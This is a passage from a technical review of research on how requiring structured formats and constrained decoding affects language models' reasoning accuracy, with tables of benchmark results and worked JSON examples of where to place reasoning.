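The most thorough measurements come from Lee and colleagues, who define the format tax as accuracy in free text minus accuracy on the same task in a required format. They used four sets of tasks: 500 competition math problems from MATH, 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, 500 logic puzzles from ZebraLogic, and 500 open-ended writing assignments from WritingBench. The first three test reasoning. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and the typesetting language LaTeX. For the math problems, each format had a place for reasoning followed by a place for the answer.

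The prompts contained a formal description of the format, worked examples, or both, and the researchers ran each version with and without constrained decoding. On the reasoning tasks, they counted a correct answer even if the output broke the format, so that formatting errors would not count as reasoning errors. Their first scoring program for MATH repeatedly missed correct answers inside the markup. When they replaced it with a language model that judged whether answers were equivalent, the average tax on MATH fell from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the apparent loss had been due to scoring errors.

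The table gives each model's average accuracy (%) on the reasoning tasks when it answered in free text, and the change in percentage points when the prompt requested a format.

| Model | Free text | Format requested | Requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
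| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The first six models are open-weight, and all six lost accuracy on average. Lee and colleagues also tested each combination of model, task and format, with and without enforcement, which gives 144 comparisons with free text for the open-weight models. Accuracy was significantly worse than in free text in 72 comparisons and significantly better in 4. The losses were most consistent on MATH, where 40 of 48 comparisons were significantly worse, followed by ZebraLogic with 26 and GPQA with 6. The low count for GPQA may be partly due to its small number of questions, since with requested JSON, Qwen3-32B lost about as much on GPQA (7.1 points)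 as on MATH (6.8).

Qwen3-8B's writing also got worse when the prompt requested LaTeX, with a language model judge rating it 13.7 points lower. Removing the markup before judging reduced the gap to 10.1 points, so most of the loss was in the prose. A limit on sequential computation doesn't easily explain this, because writing involves no chain of calculations like the one behind an order total.

### How much constrained decoding adds

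To find out where the loss came from, Lee and colleagues compared results with and without enforcement for prompts that contained both the formal description and the examples. Requesting the format without enforcing it lowered the open-weight models' scores by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant loss, 36 already had one without enforcement.

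Some effects were larger than that average. For JSON on MATH, enforcement increased SmolLM3-3B's loss from 11.9 points to 22.8 and Qwen3-32B's from 6.8 to 12.7. The format request accounts for most of the loss overall, but enforcement by the decoder also matters when a developer needs small models to solve math problems in JSON.

Across all the single-pass tests of open-weight models without thinking, enforcing the format raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Accuracy was 57.3% without enforcement and 55.7% with it, compared with 61.5% in free text, so correcting the syntax did not improve the reasoning. Enforcement is still useful when a program can read only valid output. If validity and correctness were unrelated, it would raise the share of outputs that are both valid and correct from about 32% to about 51%.

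Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that enforcement cannot hurt under certain conditions. Let x be the prompt, R the reasoning already written, and Y\* the correct answer. At each step t, let Z<sub>t</sub> be the total probability that the model gives to legal tokens after the preceding part of the correct answer. With enforcement, the probability of the correct answer becomes

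$$P_C(Y^* \mid x, R) = \frac{P(Y^* \mid x, R)}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

Each Z<sub>t</sub> is at most 1, so the division can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged. In the earlier shop example, the probabilities of the legal tokens summed to 0.50, so masking doubled the probability of `55`, the start of the correct total, from 0.20 to 0.40.

The proof assumes that the correct answer is legal and that the reasoning is already fixed. If the grammar also covers the reasoning field, masking can change the reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it could then raise or lower accuracy. They also count a correct answer as wrong if a program cannot extract it from the required format, whereas Lee and colleagues count it as right. This difference in scoring can reverse the result. In the same example, if both `55` and the illegal quotation mark, which had the other 0.50 of the probability,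 would always have led to 55.35, enforcement would lower accuracy from 70% to 40% under Lee and colleagues' scoring but raise it from 20% to 40% under Nguyen and colleagues' scoring.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested eleven open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters. With the same prompt and expected format, enforcing the format consistently maintained or improved accuracy. On Last Letter Concatenation, for example, when a second model extracted the answers from Qwen3.5-9B's free-text reasoning, enforcement raised the score from 86.8% to 89.9%. Some of these gains came from constraining the answer itself, such as its data type or length, as well as the syntax. Nguyen and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, attribute most of the gap between formats to the prompt. With enforced JSON in a single pass, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77%, with a standard deviation of 27 points across prompts and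 random seeds, much larger than the effect of enforcement.

### Shorter answers

Asking for a format also changes how much the model writes. Lee and colleagues compared about 110,000 pairs of answers to the same questions and found that the structured answer was shorter in 71% of them. The median difference was 162 tokens. Correct answers became wrong least often when the length barely changed, and most often at the extremes, where it happened more than 40% of the time. The pattern was almost the same whether or not the format was enforced.

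Part of this fits the computational explanation of why written steps help, since fewer tokens leave less room for intermediate results. But answers that became much longer also turned wrong more often, and the data can't show whether the change in length caused the errors. Difficult questions might cause both unusual lengths and unstable answers.

Many of the changes were probably ordinary variation between runs. Lee and colleagues drew one random sample per question, so even two free-text answers to the same question would sometimes disagree. When the prompt requested a format but nothing enforced it, 24.1% of the answers that were correct in free text became wrong. Those changes alone would have lowered accuracy by about 15 points, but it fell by only about 4, so changes from wrong to right must have made up most of the difference.

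### Recovering the lost accuracy

If reasoning and formatting interfere, separating them should help. Lee and colleagues tried two-pass generation, in which the first call doesn't mention the format and the second reformats the answer. Across 72 combinations of open-weight model, task and format, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 and lowered it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. In some cases accuracy was higher than with free text. The second call includes the question as well as the first answer, so the model can also correct or complete that answer while reformatting it.

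Converting the answer to the required format in a second pass can also lower the score. With a formal description of LaTeX but no examples, Qwen3-8B scored 36.3 points below free text on ZebraLogic in two passes and 31.3 points below in a single pass. When the second prompt included examples instead of the formal description, the two-pass score was 4.5 points above free text. The first call was the same in both two-pass runs, so the loss must have arisen during conversion.

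Thinking mode helped more, but less reliably. It significantly improved accuracy in 43 of the 72 combinations and lowered it in 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points overall. Part of that gain is unrelated to formats, since thinking also raised Qwen3-32B's free-text score on MATH from 84.4% to 93.7%. But thinking also almost eliminated the accuracy lost by requiring a format. With thinking on, five of the six models' formatted answers on MATH scored within about 2 points of their free-text answers, and SmolLM3-3B's scored about 3 points below. Sentences that mentioned formats made up no more than about 3% of the thinking, so the models seem to have worked on the problem first and dealt with the syntax later.

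Formats don't explain all 11 losses either. OLMo 3 7B's free-text score on ZebraLogic fell from 69.3% without thinking to 51.7% with it. Lee and colleagues limited each call to 8,192 tokens, and some runs reached that limit, so the models may not always have had enough tokens to finish. When thinking was combined with two-pass generation, OLMo 3.1 32B lost more than 12 points on MATH if it had to convert its answers to Markdown using a formal description, with or without examples.

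Thinking helped less with writing. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B's quality score was still 11.9 points lower when it wrote in LaTeX. Two-pass generation reduced the loss to 4.1 points with thinking and 6.1 points without it.

### When a format helped

Three of the four closed models did slightly better on average when prompted to use a format. GPT-5-nano, the oldest of the four, lost 5.2 points. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models avoided this loss because of training on structured output, other training or scale. Four small or inexpensive models are also too few to represent closed models in general.

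This resilience can depend on how the format is imposed. Requesting XML from GPT-5.4-nano lowered its score on MATH by only 2.7 points, but enforcing XML lowered it by 59.4. Under enforcement, the model filled the answer field with placeholders about how to proceed instead of doing the calculation. Enforcing JSON caused no similar drop, and the older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% with the same XML prompt and constraint, compared with 29.5% for GPT-5.4-nano. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model to produce structured output mainly in JSON.

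The largest genuine gains came on the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic. Requesting a format without enforcing it raised GPT-5.4-nano's score by 7.4 to 13.5 points and Grok 4.1 Fast's by 1.1 to 11.9. Lee and colleagues examined 100 cases per model in which only the structured answer was correct, and found most free-text failures were real reasoning errors. They suggest the template helped the models apply the puzzle's clues more systematically. They describe these gains as specific to logic puzzles, although Grok 4.1 Fast also improved on MATH by 1.4 to 5.6 points.

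Some apparent gains among the open-weight models mainly reflect poor free-text answers. On ZebraLogic, 16% of OLMo 3.1 32B's free-text replies were guesses with no reasoning, which a required reasoning field prevented. Nemotron 3 Nano often began its free-text answers with a table and filled it in before working through the clues, whereas JSON made it reason in sequence. SmolLM3-3B scored 22.9% on GPQA in free text, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so almost any change could help.

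### Why the results differ

The older studies, by Tam and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues, can be compared directly because both tested free text against a prompt that requested JSON on GSM8K, and two of their models were the same or closely related. Yuan and colleagues' figures here count invalid output as wrong.

| Model | Study | Free text | JSON requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
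| Claude 3 Haiku | Tam and colleagues | 86.5 | 23.4 | −63.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Tam and colleagues | 76.6 | 49.3 | −27.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Tam and colleagues | 74.7 | 48.9 | −25.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yuan and colleagues | 83.6 | 58.6 | −25.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Yuan and colleagues | 87.9 | 71.1 | −16.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Yuan and colleagues | 87.5 | 84.7 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Tam and colleagues | 86.5 | 84.2 | −2.3 |
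| GPT-oss-20B | Yuan and colleagues | 96.2 | 95.4 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o | Yuan and colleagues | 95.4 | 95.1 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Tam and colleagues | 89.3 | 89.2 | −0.1 |

The studies found nearly the same results for Gemma-2-9B and the two versions of Llama. They reached opposite conclusions mostly because the other models they tested differed. Invalid output also accounts for much of the loss in some cases. When Yuan and colleagues kept only the questions for which Phi-3.5-mini had produced valid output, its loss shrank from 16.8 points to 3.0. Llama-3.1-8B still lost 23.8 points when measured the same way.

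Task difficulty also matters. GPT-4o already had a near-perfect score on GSM8K, while the competition problems and logic puzzles in Lee and colleagues' study left more room for errors. Fan (2026) likewise found in *Capacity, Not Format* that the harm from JSON depends on how close a task is to the limit of a model's ability.

Better prompts can recover some of the lost accuracy, as Kurt's 78% for Llama-3-8B on GSM8K suggests. They seem to help most when the original prompt left out something essential, such as the field names. Lee and colleagues included worked examples and full descriptions of the format, but most of the loss remained.

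Most of these experiments gave the model somewhere to write its reasoning, but the schema for the shop's order has no field for the subtotal of 61.50 and forbids extra fields. A model without a thinking mode therefore has to produce the total almost directly. The loss in accuracy is probably closer to the large gap between direct answers and chain of thought that Kurtulush found on math problems than to the few points that Lee and colleagues measured. Adding a reasoning field before the total would probably improve accuracy more than switching from JSON to another format.

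## How can reasoning be kept separate from formatting?

The shop's schema has no place for the subtotal, so a developer who wants the model to write it out has to add one. The reasoning can go inside the record, before it, in a thinking phase or in a separate call. These options differ in what the model has already written when it reaches the total, and in whether the format's rules also apply to the reasoning.

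### Five layouts for one order

A developer who thinks of the working as a note for the reader may put it at the end:

```json
{"lines": [{"quantity": 3, "unit_price": 14.50},
           {"quantity": 2, "unit_price": 9.00}],
 "discount_percent": 10, "total": 61.50,
 "explanation": "43.50 + 18.00 = 61.50. Taking off 10% leaves 55.35."}
```

The explanation is right and the total is wrong. When the model wrote the total, it had only the request, the lines and the discount to go on. If x is all of that text, t the total and e the explanation, then

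$$P(t, e \mid x) = P(t \mid x)\, P(e \mid x, t)$$

The explanation does not appear in the first factor, so its text cannot change the total. Mentioning an explanation field in the prompt might change the total slightly, because the prompt is part of x. The total affects the explanation, and a model that has written 61.50 may then justify it. This layout uses as many tokens as one with the working first, and it helps only if a reader or a checking program notices that the explanation contradicts the total.

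*Structured outputs* (dylancastillo.co, 2024) tested GPT-4o on reasoning questions from LiveBench, using JSON responses with the reasoning field either before or after the answer field. GPT-4o got 46.7% right with the reasoning first and 33.3% with the answer first. JSON mode did not enforce the order of the fields, so the test script rejected responses with the fields in the wrong order and tried again.

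dottxt's guide to chain of thought presents reasoning as a way to improve accuracy, but its sample record starts with the label, followed by the evidence, a summary and a confidence score. The evidence can therefore inform the summary and the score but not the label. The label may still be well founded, because the example runs on GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before it replies.

Moving the working ahead of the total solves the problem:

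```json
{"lines": [{"quantity": 3, "unit_price": 14.50},
           {"quantity": 2, "unit_price": 9.00}],
 "discount_percent": 10,
 "working": "43.50 + 18.00 = 61.50; 10% is 6.15; 61.50 - 6.15 = 55.35",
 "total": 55.35}
```

The model can now copy 55.35 from the text just before it. This takes a few dozen extra tokens and no extra call. But the schema guarantees only that the working is a string, so the model could leave it empty. JSON also requires quotation marks and line breaks inside the string to be escaped.

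The provider's software may also change the order of the fields. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, Claude writes required fields first, in the order of the schema, and then optional ones. A developer might mark `working` as optional because the shop has no use for it, and Claude would then write it after the total. A forum post, *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*, quotes Google's documentation from 2025 or earlier as saying that Gemini sorts fields alphabetically by default. That would put `working` after `total`, but a field named `reasoning` before it. Google may have changed the rule since, so the order is worth checking in real output.

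The model can also reason in plain text and then write the record in the same reply:

```text
3 × 14.50 = 43.50 and 2 × 9.00 = 18.00, together 61.50.
10% of that is 6.15, so the total is 55.35.

{"lines": [{"quantity": 3, "unit_price": 14.50},
           {"quantity": 2, "unit_price": 9.00}],
 "discount_percent": 10, "total": 55.35}
```

The cost is about the same, and the reasoning no longer has to fit inside a JSON string. But the shop's software has to find where the record begins, which is harder if the reasoning contains braces or a rough draft of the record. Ordinary constrained decoding doesn't help, because it would block the first word of the reasoning.

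With a thinking mode, the provider's or server's software does the separating:

```text
Thinking block:
43.50 + 18.00 = 61.50. 10% is 6.15. 61.50 - 6.15 = 55.35.

Reply:
{"lines": [{"quantity": 3, "unit_price": 14.50},
           {"quantity": 2, "unit_price": 9.00}],
 "discount_percent": 10, "total": 55.35}
```

The model can still use its reasoning when it writes the total, and the shop receives only JSON. But the developer has less control over the length of the reasoning, and a model may use hundreds of tokens on an order that needs a few dozen. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) describes two failures that can occur when the format constraint starts at the marker that ends the reasoning. The model may run out of tokens before it finishes reasoning and leave the answer empty. It may also skip the reasoning and never write the marker, so the constraint is never applied to its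 answer. To prevent the second failure, the software can require the first token to begin either the reasoning or a valid answer.

Two-pass generation puts the reasoning and the record in separate calls:

```text
Output of the first call:
The two lines come to 61.50. With 10% off, the total is 55.35.

Output of the second call:
{"lines": [{"quantity": 3, "unit_price": 14.50},
           {"quantity": 2, "unit_price": 9.00}],
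 "discount_percent": 10, "total": 55.35}
```

The prompt for the second call already contains the total. The developer can apply a schema to that call alone, even with a closed model, and can use a smaller model for it. But the second call can't start until the first has finished, and it has to process the request and the first answer again. The model can also miscopy a value or change one that was right. Still, two-pass generation recovered much of the format tax in Lee and colleagues' tests.

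### What current services allow

Anthropic offers schemas on all its Claude models. Claude can use its thinking when it writes the JSON, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*. A schema field that asks for step-by-step reasoning may lead Claude to refuse the request, so thinking mode is a safer place for the shop's reasoning than a field in the record. Anthropic advises developers to ask for a short explanation in the output and leave the reasoning to the thinking blocks.

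OpenAI's *Structured outputs* instead includes the steps in the schema for its math tutor example. The schema puts a list of steps, each with an explanation and a result, before the final answer. The example uses GPT-5.6. When a model already reasons before replying, a list of steps like this mainly helps the reader, here a student.

Both companies distinguish a schema for the reply from a schema for function calls. The arguments of a function call are also a record, so the order of their fields matters. Anthropic lets developers use both schemas in one request, so Claude can call functions with valid arguments and then return a valid record. The shop could provide a function that adds up an order, and the result would be in the text before Claude wrote the total. Cohere's *How do Structured Outputs Work?* describes the same two kinds of schema, but Cohere's strict function calls are still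 experimental. Cohere also warns that a prompt for its JSON mode must explicitly ask for JSON, or the model may produce an endless stream of characters.

The first request with a new schema takes longer because the service has to turn the schema into a grammar, which Anthropic then keeps for 24 hours after its last use. Anthropic also adds a description of the format to the prompt and charges for those tokens. Even with a schema, the output may be invalid if the model refuses the request or reaches the length limit.

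Developers who run open-weight models can get the same separation from vLLM, a free program for serving them. In vLLM's *OpenAI Chat Completion Structured Outputs With Reasoning*, the schema applies only to a reasoning model's final output, not to its thinking. With access to the model's probabilities, developers can also choose when the constraint starts.

### CRANE and its theorem

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that a strict grammar can make a problem unsolvable for a language model. The theorem covers grammars that permit only a finite set of outputs, such as "yes" and "no". Under such a grammar, the model can write only a fixed number of tokens, so it can take only a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the input is.

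Such a model can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which is like AC⁰ except that its gates can also check whether at least a set number of their inputs are 1. Deciding whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links is almost certainly outside TC⁰, because otherwise two classes that most researchers consider different would be the same. A model that may write only "yes" or "no" therefore almost certainly can't solve this problem for networks of every size.

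This limit no longer applies if the grammar permits reasoning symbols before the answer, much as in Li and colleagues' theorem. The loss therefore comes from a grammar that doesn't allow reasoning steps, not from constrained decoding itself.

Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether the loss extends to grammars with infinitely many outputs. The shop's schema allows infinitely many outputs because the list of lines can be any length. The theorem does cover a record that contains only a label from a fixed list.

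The decoding method CRANE starts without any constraint. The model is prompted, with examples, to put formulas between the delimiters `<<` and `>>`. The software checks the output after each token. Once the model writes `<<`, the software enforces the grammar until the model writes `>>`, then lifts the constraint. This can happen several times, since models often write intermediate formulas too.

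The main test was a version of GSM-Symbolic in which variables replace the numbers and the model has to write a formula. Nine open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters scored 2 to 10 points higher with CRANE than with an unconstrained chain of thought, and 3 to 18 points higher than with the grammar enforced from the start. For example, Llama-3.1-8B got 26% right with the grammar enforced from the start, 30% with an unconstrained chain of thought and 33% with CRANE. But models couldn't write out their reasoning when the grammar was enforced from the start, so CRANE's gains over that method show the value of a chain of thought as much as the value of switching. CRANE's outputs were also roughly 5 to 16 times as long as that method's.

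In the second test, FOLIO, the model translates 203 reasoning problems into formal logic, and a program called Prover9 works out the answers. This test was fairer because the grammar for Prover9 allows comments, so models could reason even when the constraint applied throughout. CRANE scored 3 to 7 points higher than full constraint on three models.

### Waiting for a trigger

*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the switch so that it happens only once. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token. The software then enforces the schema until the record is complete, and then stops.

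Accuracy can depend heavily on which token triggers the constraint. The opening brace that starts a JSON record is a poor trigger because models also write braces in the middle of their reasoning, probably in mathematical notation. Qwen3.5-9B scored 61.9% on GSM8K when the brace was one of two triggers and 93.4% when the end token was the only one. With the end token as the only trigger, the model finishes its answer, and the software then makes it write the record before the reply ends. This added about 5 to 20 tokens and produced valid JSON every time.

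The same experiments compare a reasoning field inside constrained JSON with free reasoning followed by JSON. The table gives the accuracy (%) of each, in that order, without worked examples.

| Model | GSM8K | Last Letter Concatenation | Shuffled Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66.9 → 76.2 | 45.4 → 69.7 | 27.7 → 44.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.5 → 88.8 | 41.9 → 62.2 | 81.1 → 78.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.2 → 91.8 | 78.4 → 74.0 | 84.6 → 89.2 |
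| Qwen3.5-2B | 69.1 → 71.4 | unclear | 61.7 → 50.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.6 → 90.7 | 71.6 → 88.4 | 84.3 → 89.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.7 → 93.4 | 77.0 → 91.7 | 92.7 → 95.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 46.7 → 83.0 | 13.9 → 65.3 | 30.4 → 35.3 |

(The paper prints identical constrained scores for Qwen3.5-2B on the first two tasks, which looks like a copying error.)

Free reasoning did better in 17 of the 20 clear comparisons, often by only a few points. Some of the gap comes from unfinished outputs. On GSM8K, 8% of Qwen3.5-9B's constrained outputs did not parse, probably because they reached the length limit, and these failures alone could explain its 7.7-point loss. The prompts also described a prose answer, which may have put the JSON field at a disadvantage.

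Writing the record after the reasoning doesn't guarantee that the two agree. In one GSM8K example, the reasoning ended with "$52,500" but the record contained "52", presumably because the constraint did not allow a comma inside a number. In another, the answer in the reasoning was 0, but the record contained 30.

Nguyen and colleagues also report much higher scores than CRANE's on GSM-Symbolic, such as 59% against 33% for Llama-3.1-8B. But they graded their own outputs by hand and accepted any form of division or rounding, while Banerjee and colleagues graded CRANE's outputs with an automatic equivalence test. This difference makes it impossible to judge the size of the lead.

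### Drafting before constraining

In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) generate output in two passes. A model first writes an unconstrained draft, and then the same model or a smaller one writes the record under a constraint.

Reddy and colleagues base their explanation on feasible mass, their term for the total probability α that the model gives to legal tokens at each step. They measure the distortion from masking by adding up log(1/α) over the steps and averaging over the outputs. Suppose a model is about to answer the shop in prose and gives the opening brace a probability of only 0.02. Forcing the brace adds log₂(1/0.02), or about 5.6 bits. If a draft with the finished calculation raises that probability to 0.90, forcing the brace adds only 0.15 bits. They argue that a model forced through many unlikely tokens continues a text it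 would rarely have written, and gives worse answers as a result.

Drafting improved the score in every combination of six models and four datasets, raising the average from 32.9% to 43.5%. On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B rose from 15.2% to 39.0%, and Qwen2.5-14B from 86.4% to 95.2%. On 500 MATH problems, asking for JSON lowered the models' scores by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and enforcing it lowered them by another 9 to 28. This appears to contradict Lee and colleagues, who attributed most of the loss from formatting to the request.

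The likely reason is that the schema, in the example that Reddy and colleagues print, has a single field for the answer. A model that is merely asked for this format can still write out its reasoning first, while an enforced schema makes it answer directly. The model's error in the example is consistent with this explanation. Asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81, the constrained model answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1 and two steps short of the correct answer, 14. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, where the constrained record did have a reasoning field, most of the larger models lost far less on GSM8K.

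Lost calculation steps can't fully explain why drafting helps. Short summaries need no arithmetic, yet a language model judging them preferred the drafted ones about 80% of the time. Having a first version to revise may be useful in itself.

### Training a model to reason inside the record

Instead of moving the reasoning out of the record, developers can train a model to reason within it. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, call their method Thoughts of Structure. The model writes JSON5, an extension of JSON that allows comments, and uses the comments to reason about each field before filling it in:

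```text
{
  // two lines: 3 boxes at 14.50 and 2 at 9.00
  "lines": [{"quantity": 3, "unit_price": 14.50},
            {"quantity": 2, "unit_price": 9.00}],
  // the customer gets 10% off
  "discount_percent": 10,
  // 43.50 + 18.00 = 61.50, less 6.15
  "total": 55.35
}
```

During training, the model writes several responses to each task. A schema validator, which ignores comments in the output, and a second model score the responses, and the training procedure makes those that beat the average of the others more likely. A plain pass or fail gives the model little to learn from when one missing bracket invalidates a long record. Lu and colleagues therefore built a validator that scores the share of correct tokens and keeps checking after a syntax error.

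They tested the models on SchemaBench, their own benchmark of real schemas, many of them long and full of conditions. The task is to produce any record that satisfies the schema, including the instructions in its field descriptions. Llama-3.2-3B scored 28.5% before training and 31.2% after training on 10,000 samples with a pass-or-fail reward. Adding the comments raised the score to 44.9%, while adding the finer validator instead raised it to 35.6%.

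Reasoning therefore improved validity here. Written steps seem unlikely to fix a missing bracket, but a complex schema requires the model to work out which rules apply to each field. However, when Lu and colleagues added the comments, the score on MATH problems fell from 39.4% to 36.6%.

With full training, the 3B model reached 72.5% on SchemaBench and Llama-3.1-8B reached 79.7%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-4o. Constrained decoding with XGrammar got Llama-3.1-8B only to 7.7%, because XGrammar did not support most of the schemas. Training doesn't guarantee valid output, but it can work on schemas that a constrained decoding program can't handle. In *RL-Struct* (2025), a later study of reinforcement learning for structured output, the model learned the syntax first and then improved the content.

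### When a solver does the reasoning

A constraint can also improve accuracy when the model writes no reasoning steps and another program does the reasoning. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Makes Large Language Models Better Logical Parsers*, Raspanti, Ozcelebi and Holenderski (2025) had 13 open-weight models translate problems into a formal language, with and without an enforced grammar. Prover9 then solved the logic problems from FOLIO, and SymPy, a Python library for algebra, solved the word problems from GSM-Symbolic.

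Without worked examples in the prompt, enforcing the grammar improved every model's FOLIO score. Gemma-2-9B went from 23% to 51%, mainly because the share of its translations that Prover9 could run rose from 41% to 90%. Prover9 worked out the answer, so the grammar didn't restrict any reasoning that the answer depended on. Invalid translations scored zero, so correct syntax could raise scores a great deal.

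The smallest models' gains overstate how well they translated the problems. About 35% of Gemma-2-2B's translations that ran led to the right answer, close to what guessing would achieve among FOLIO's three possible answers. The grammar ensured that the translations were valid, but not that they were faithful to the problem.

This is another reason for the shop to calculate the total with ordinary software. If the schema had no total, a constraint could guarantee the syntax, and the model would not have to do arithmetic without writing out the steps.

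Enforcing the grammar stopped helping some larger models once the prompt included examples. With five examples and no enforcement, Qwen2.5-14B wrote expressions that SymPy could run 96% of the time on GSM-Symbolic, but enforcing the grammar lowered its accuracy from 56% to 36%. Raspanti and colleagues attribute such losses to bias from masking. The losses may also occur because turning a word problem into a formula takes some reasoning, and a grammar that permits only the formula leaves no room for it.

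## Can reasoning make a structured output less valid or less accurate?

A grammar that leaves no room for reasoning can lower accuracy, but reasoning can also make an output less valid or less accurate when the model has plenty of room for it. The model may miss a minor rule while planning the content, run out of tokens before finishing the record, or choose the wrong function because of its reasoning. Some measured losses are very large, but most come from small or superseded models, and part of the harm may come from how the experiments cut off or scored the reasoning.

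### Forgotten rules

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared direct answers with chain-of-thought answers on two benchmarks whose prompts set rules for the output. IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three rules that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions whose rules can depend on one another, so breaking one may cause the model to break others. The chain-of-thought prompt told the model to think step by step about the constraints and to mark where its thinking and its answer began.

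Li and colleagues report that reasoning lowered the scores of 13 of 14 models on IFEval and of every model on ComplexBench, but their printed IFEval results cover only 13 models, 12 of which got worse. The median loss was 5.9 points. Llama-3-8B fell furthest, from 75.2% to 59.0%, while DeepSeek-V3 lost less than a point and Mixtral-8x7B gained 3.4. Trained reasoning did little damage to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 90.6% without its thinking mode and 90.2% with it.

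The researchers then read all the IFEval cases and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench to find where reasoning had changed the result. Reasoning often helped with formatting, such as producing valid JSON or Markdown and putting quotation marks around a whole reply. It also helped with exact wording. One prompt asked for a cover letter that ended with a particular phrase and nothing after it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a full stop when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it wrote that nothing could follow the phrase and left the full stop out.

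The losses also followed two patterns. Sometimes the model focused on the content and broke a simple rule, such as a word limit or a lower-case requirement. In other cases it added something meant to be helpful, such as an English explanation in a reply that had to be all in another language. Both happened in one answer to a prompt for a hotel advertisement, which banned commas and told the model to repeat the request first. With reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeated one more sentence of the request than it did without reasoning, and that sentence contained a comma.

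For the shop's order, the equivalent mistakes would be adding a friendly sentence before the JSON or an extra field with an explanation. Constrained decoding can block both, but it can't stop the model from breaking a rule such as "leave out cancelled items". Li and colleagues don't say how often each pattern occurred, so their study doesn't show whether reasoning made JSON more valid on average.

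### Rules applied to the reasoning

Some of the measured loss may come from how responses were scored. One IFEval prompt asked for a haiku in Italian without commas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's haiku had no commas, but the scoring program recorded a violation because the reasoning before it contained some. Li and colleagues present this as an example of reasoning doing harm, although they also say they scored the model's answers. The scoring must have been inconsistent, because the same response passed the Italian-only rule even though its reasoning was in English. It is unclear how many other results this affected.

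Models rarely follow such rules in their reasoning. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six open-weight reasoning models 300 questions, each with a rule such as a word limit, capital letters only or JSON formatting. On average, the models followed the rule 57.3% of the time when it applied to the answer and 15.6% when it applied to the reasoning. None of them wrote its reasoning in JSON when told to, although GPT-OSS-120B wrote 75% of its answers in JSON when the rule applied to the answer. A test that scores the reasoning and the answer together can therefore count many failures that would not affect a program that reads only the answer.

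### Does reasoning draw attention away from the rules?

Li and colleagues suspected that reasoning made models pay less attention to the rules. In a transformer, attention is the mechanism that lets the model use earlier tokens. For each new token, every layer assigns weights to the tokens before it, and these weights add up to 1. The researchers had GPT-4o find the words in each prompt that stated a rule. If C is the set of those tokens, the constraint attention of layer l at step t is their average weight:

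$$\alpha^{(l,t)} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(l,t)}$$

Here α is the weight on token j, averaged over the layer's attention heads, which are separate attention calculations that run in parallel. The researchers averaged α over all the answer's tokens, then subtracted the result with reasoning from the result without it. Attention was usually lower with reasoning. The drop was larger on average when reasoning had made the answer worse, especially in the early and middle layers. They show this for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B.

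Some of this drop is unavoidable. If a model spreads its attention evenly over 200 tokens, each gets a weight of 0.005. After another 200 tokens of reasoning, each gets 0.0025, even if the model treats the rules just as before. The reasoning may also restate a rule, and the measure doesn't count attention to the restatement.

The difference in attention between better and worse answers is more informative because the model reasoned before giving both, but it doesn't show that lower attention caused the failures. If diluting attention were the main cause, longer reasoning should do more harm. Li and colleagues found almost no relationship between the length of the reasoning and the change in score, with correlations between −0.18 and 0.15.

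### Attempts to repair the loss

The researchers tried four fixes. One was to add examples of correct reasoning to the prompt, but this lowered Llama-3.1-70B's IFEval score from 77.3% to 44.5%. Another was to have the model check its answer against the rules in a second call. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 57.7% to 74.3%, above the 63.6% it had scored without reasoning. But the check lowered the scores of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and it made most models worse on ComplexBench.

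In the same study, models that could decide whether to reason did so too often. The fix that worked most consistently was a separate classifier, trained for each model to predict whether reasoning would help with a given prompt. It raised Llama-3-8B's score on IFEval from 59.0% to 69.7%.

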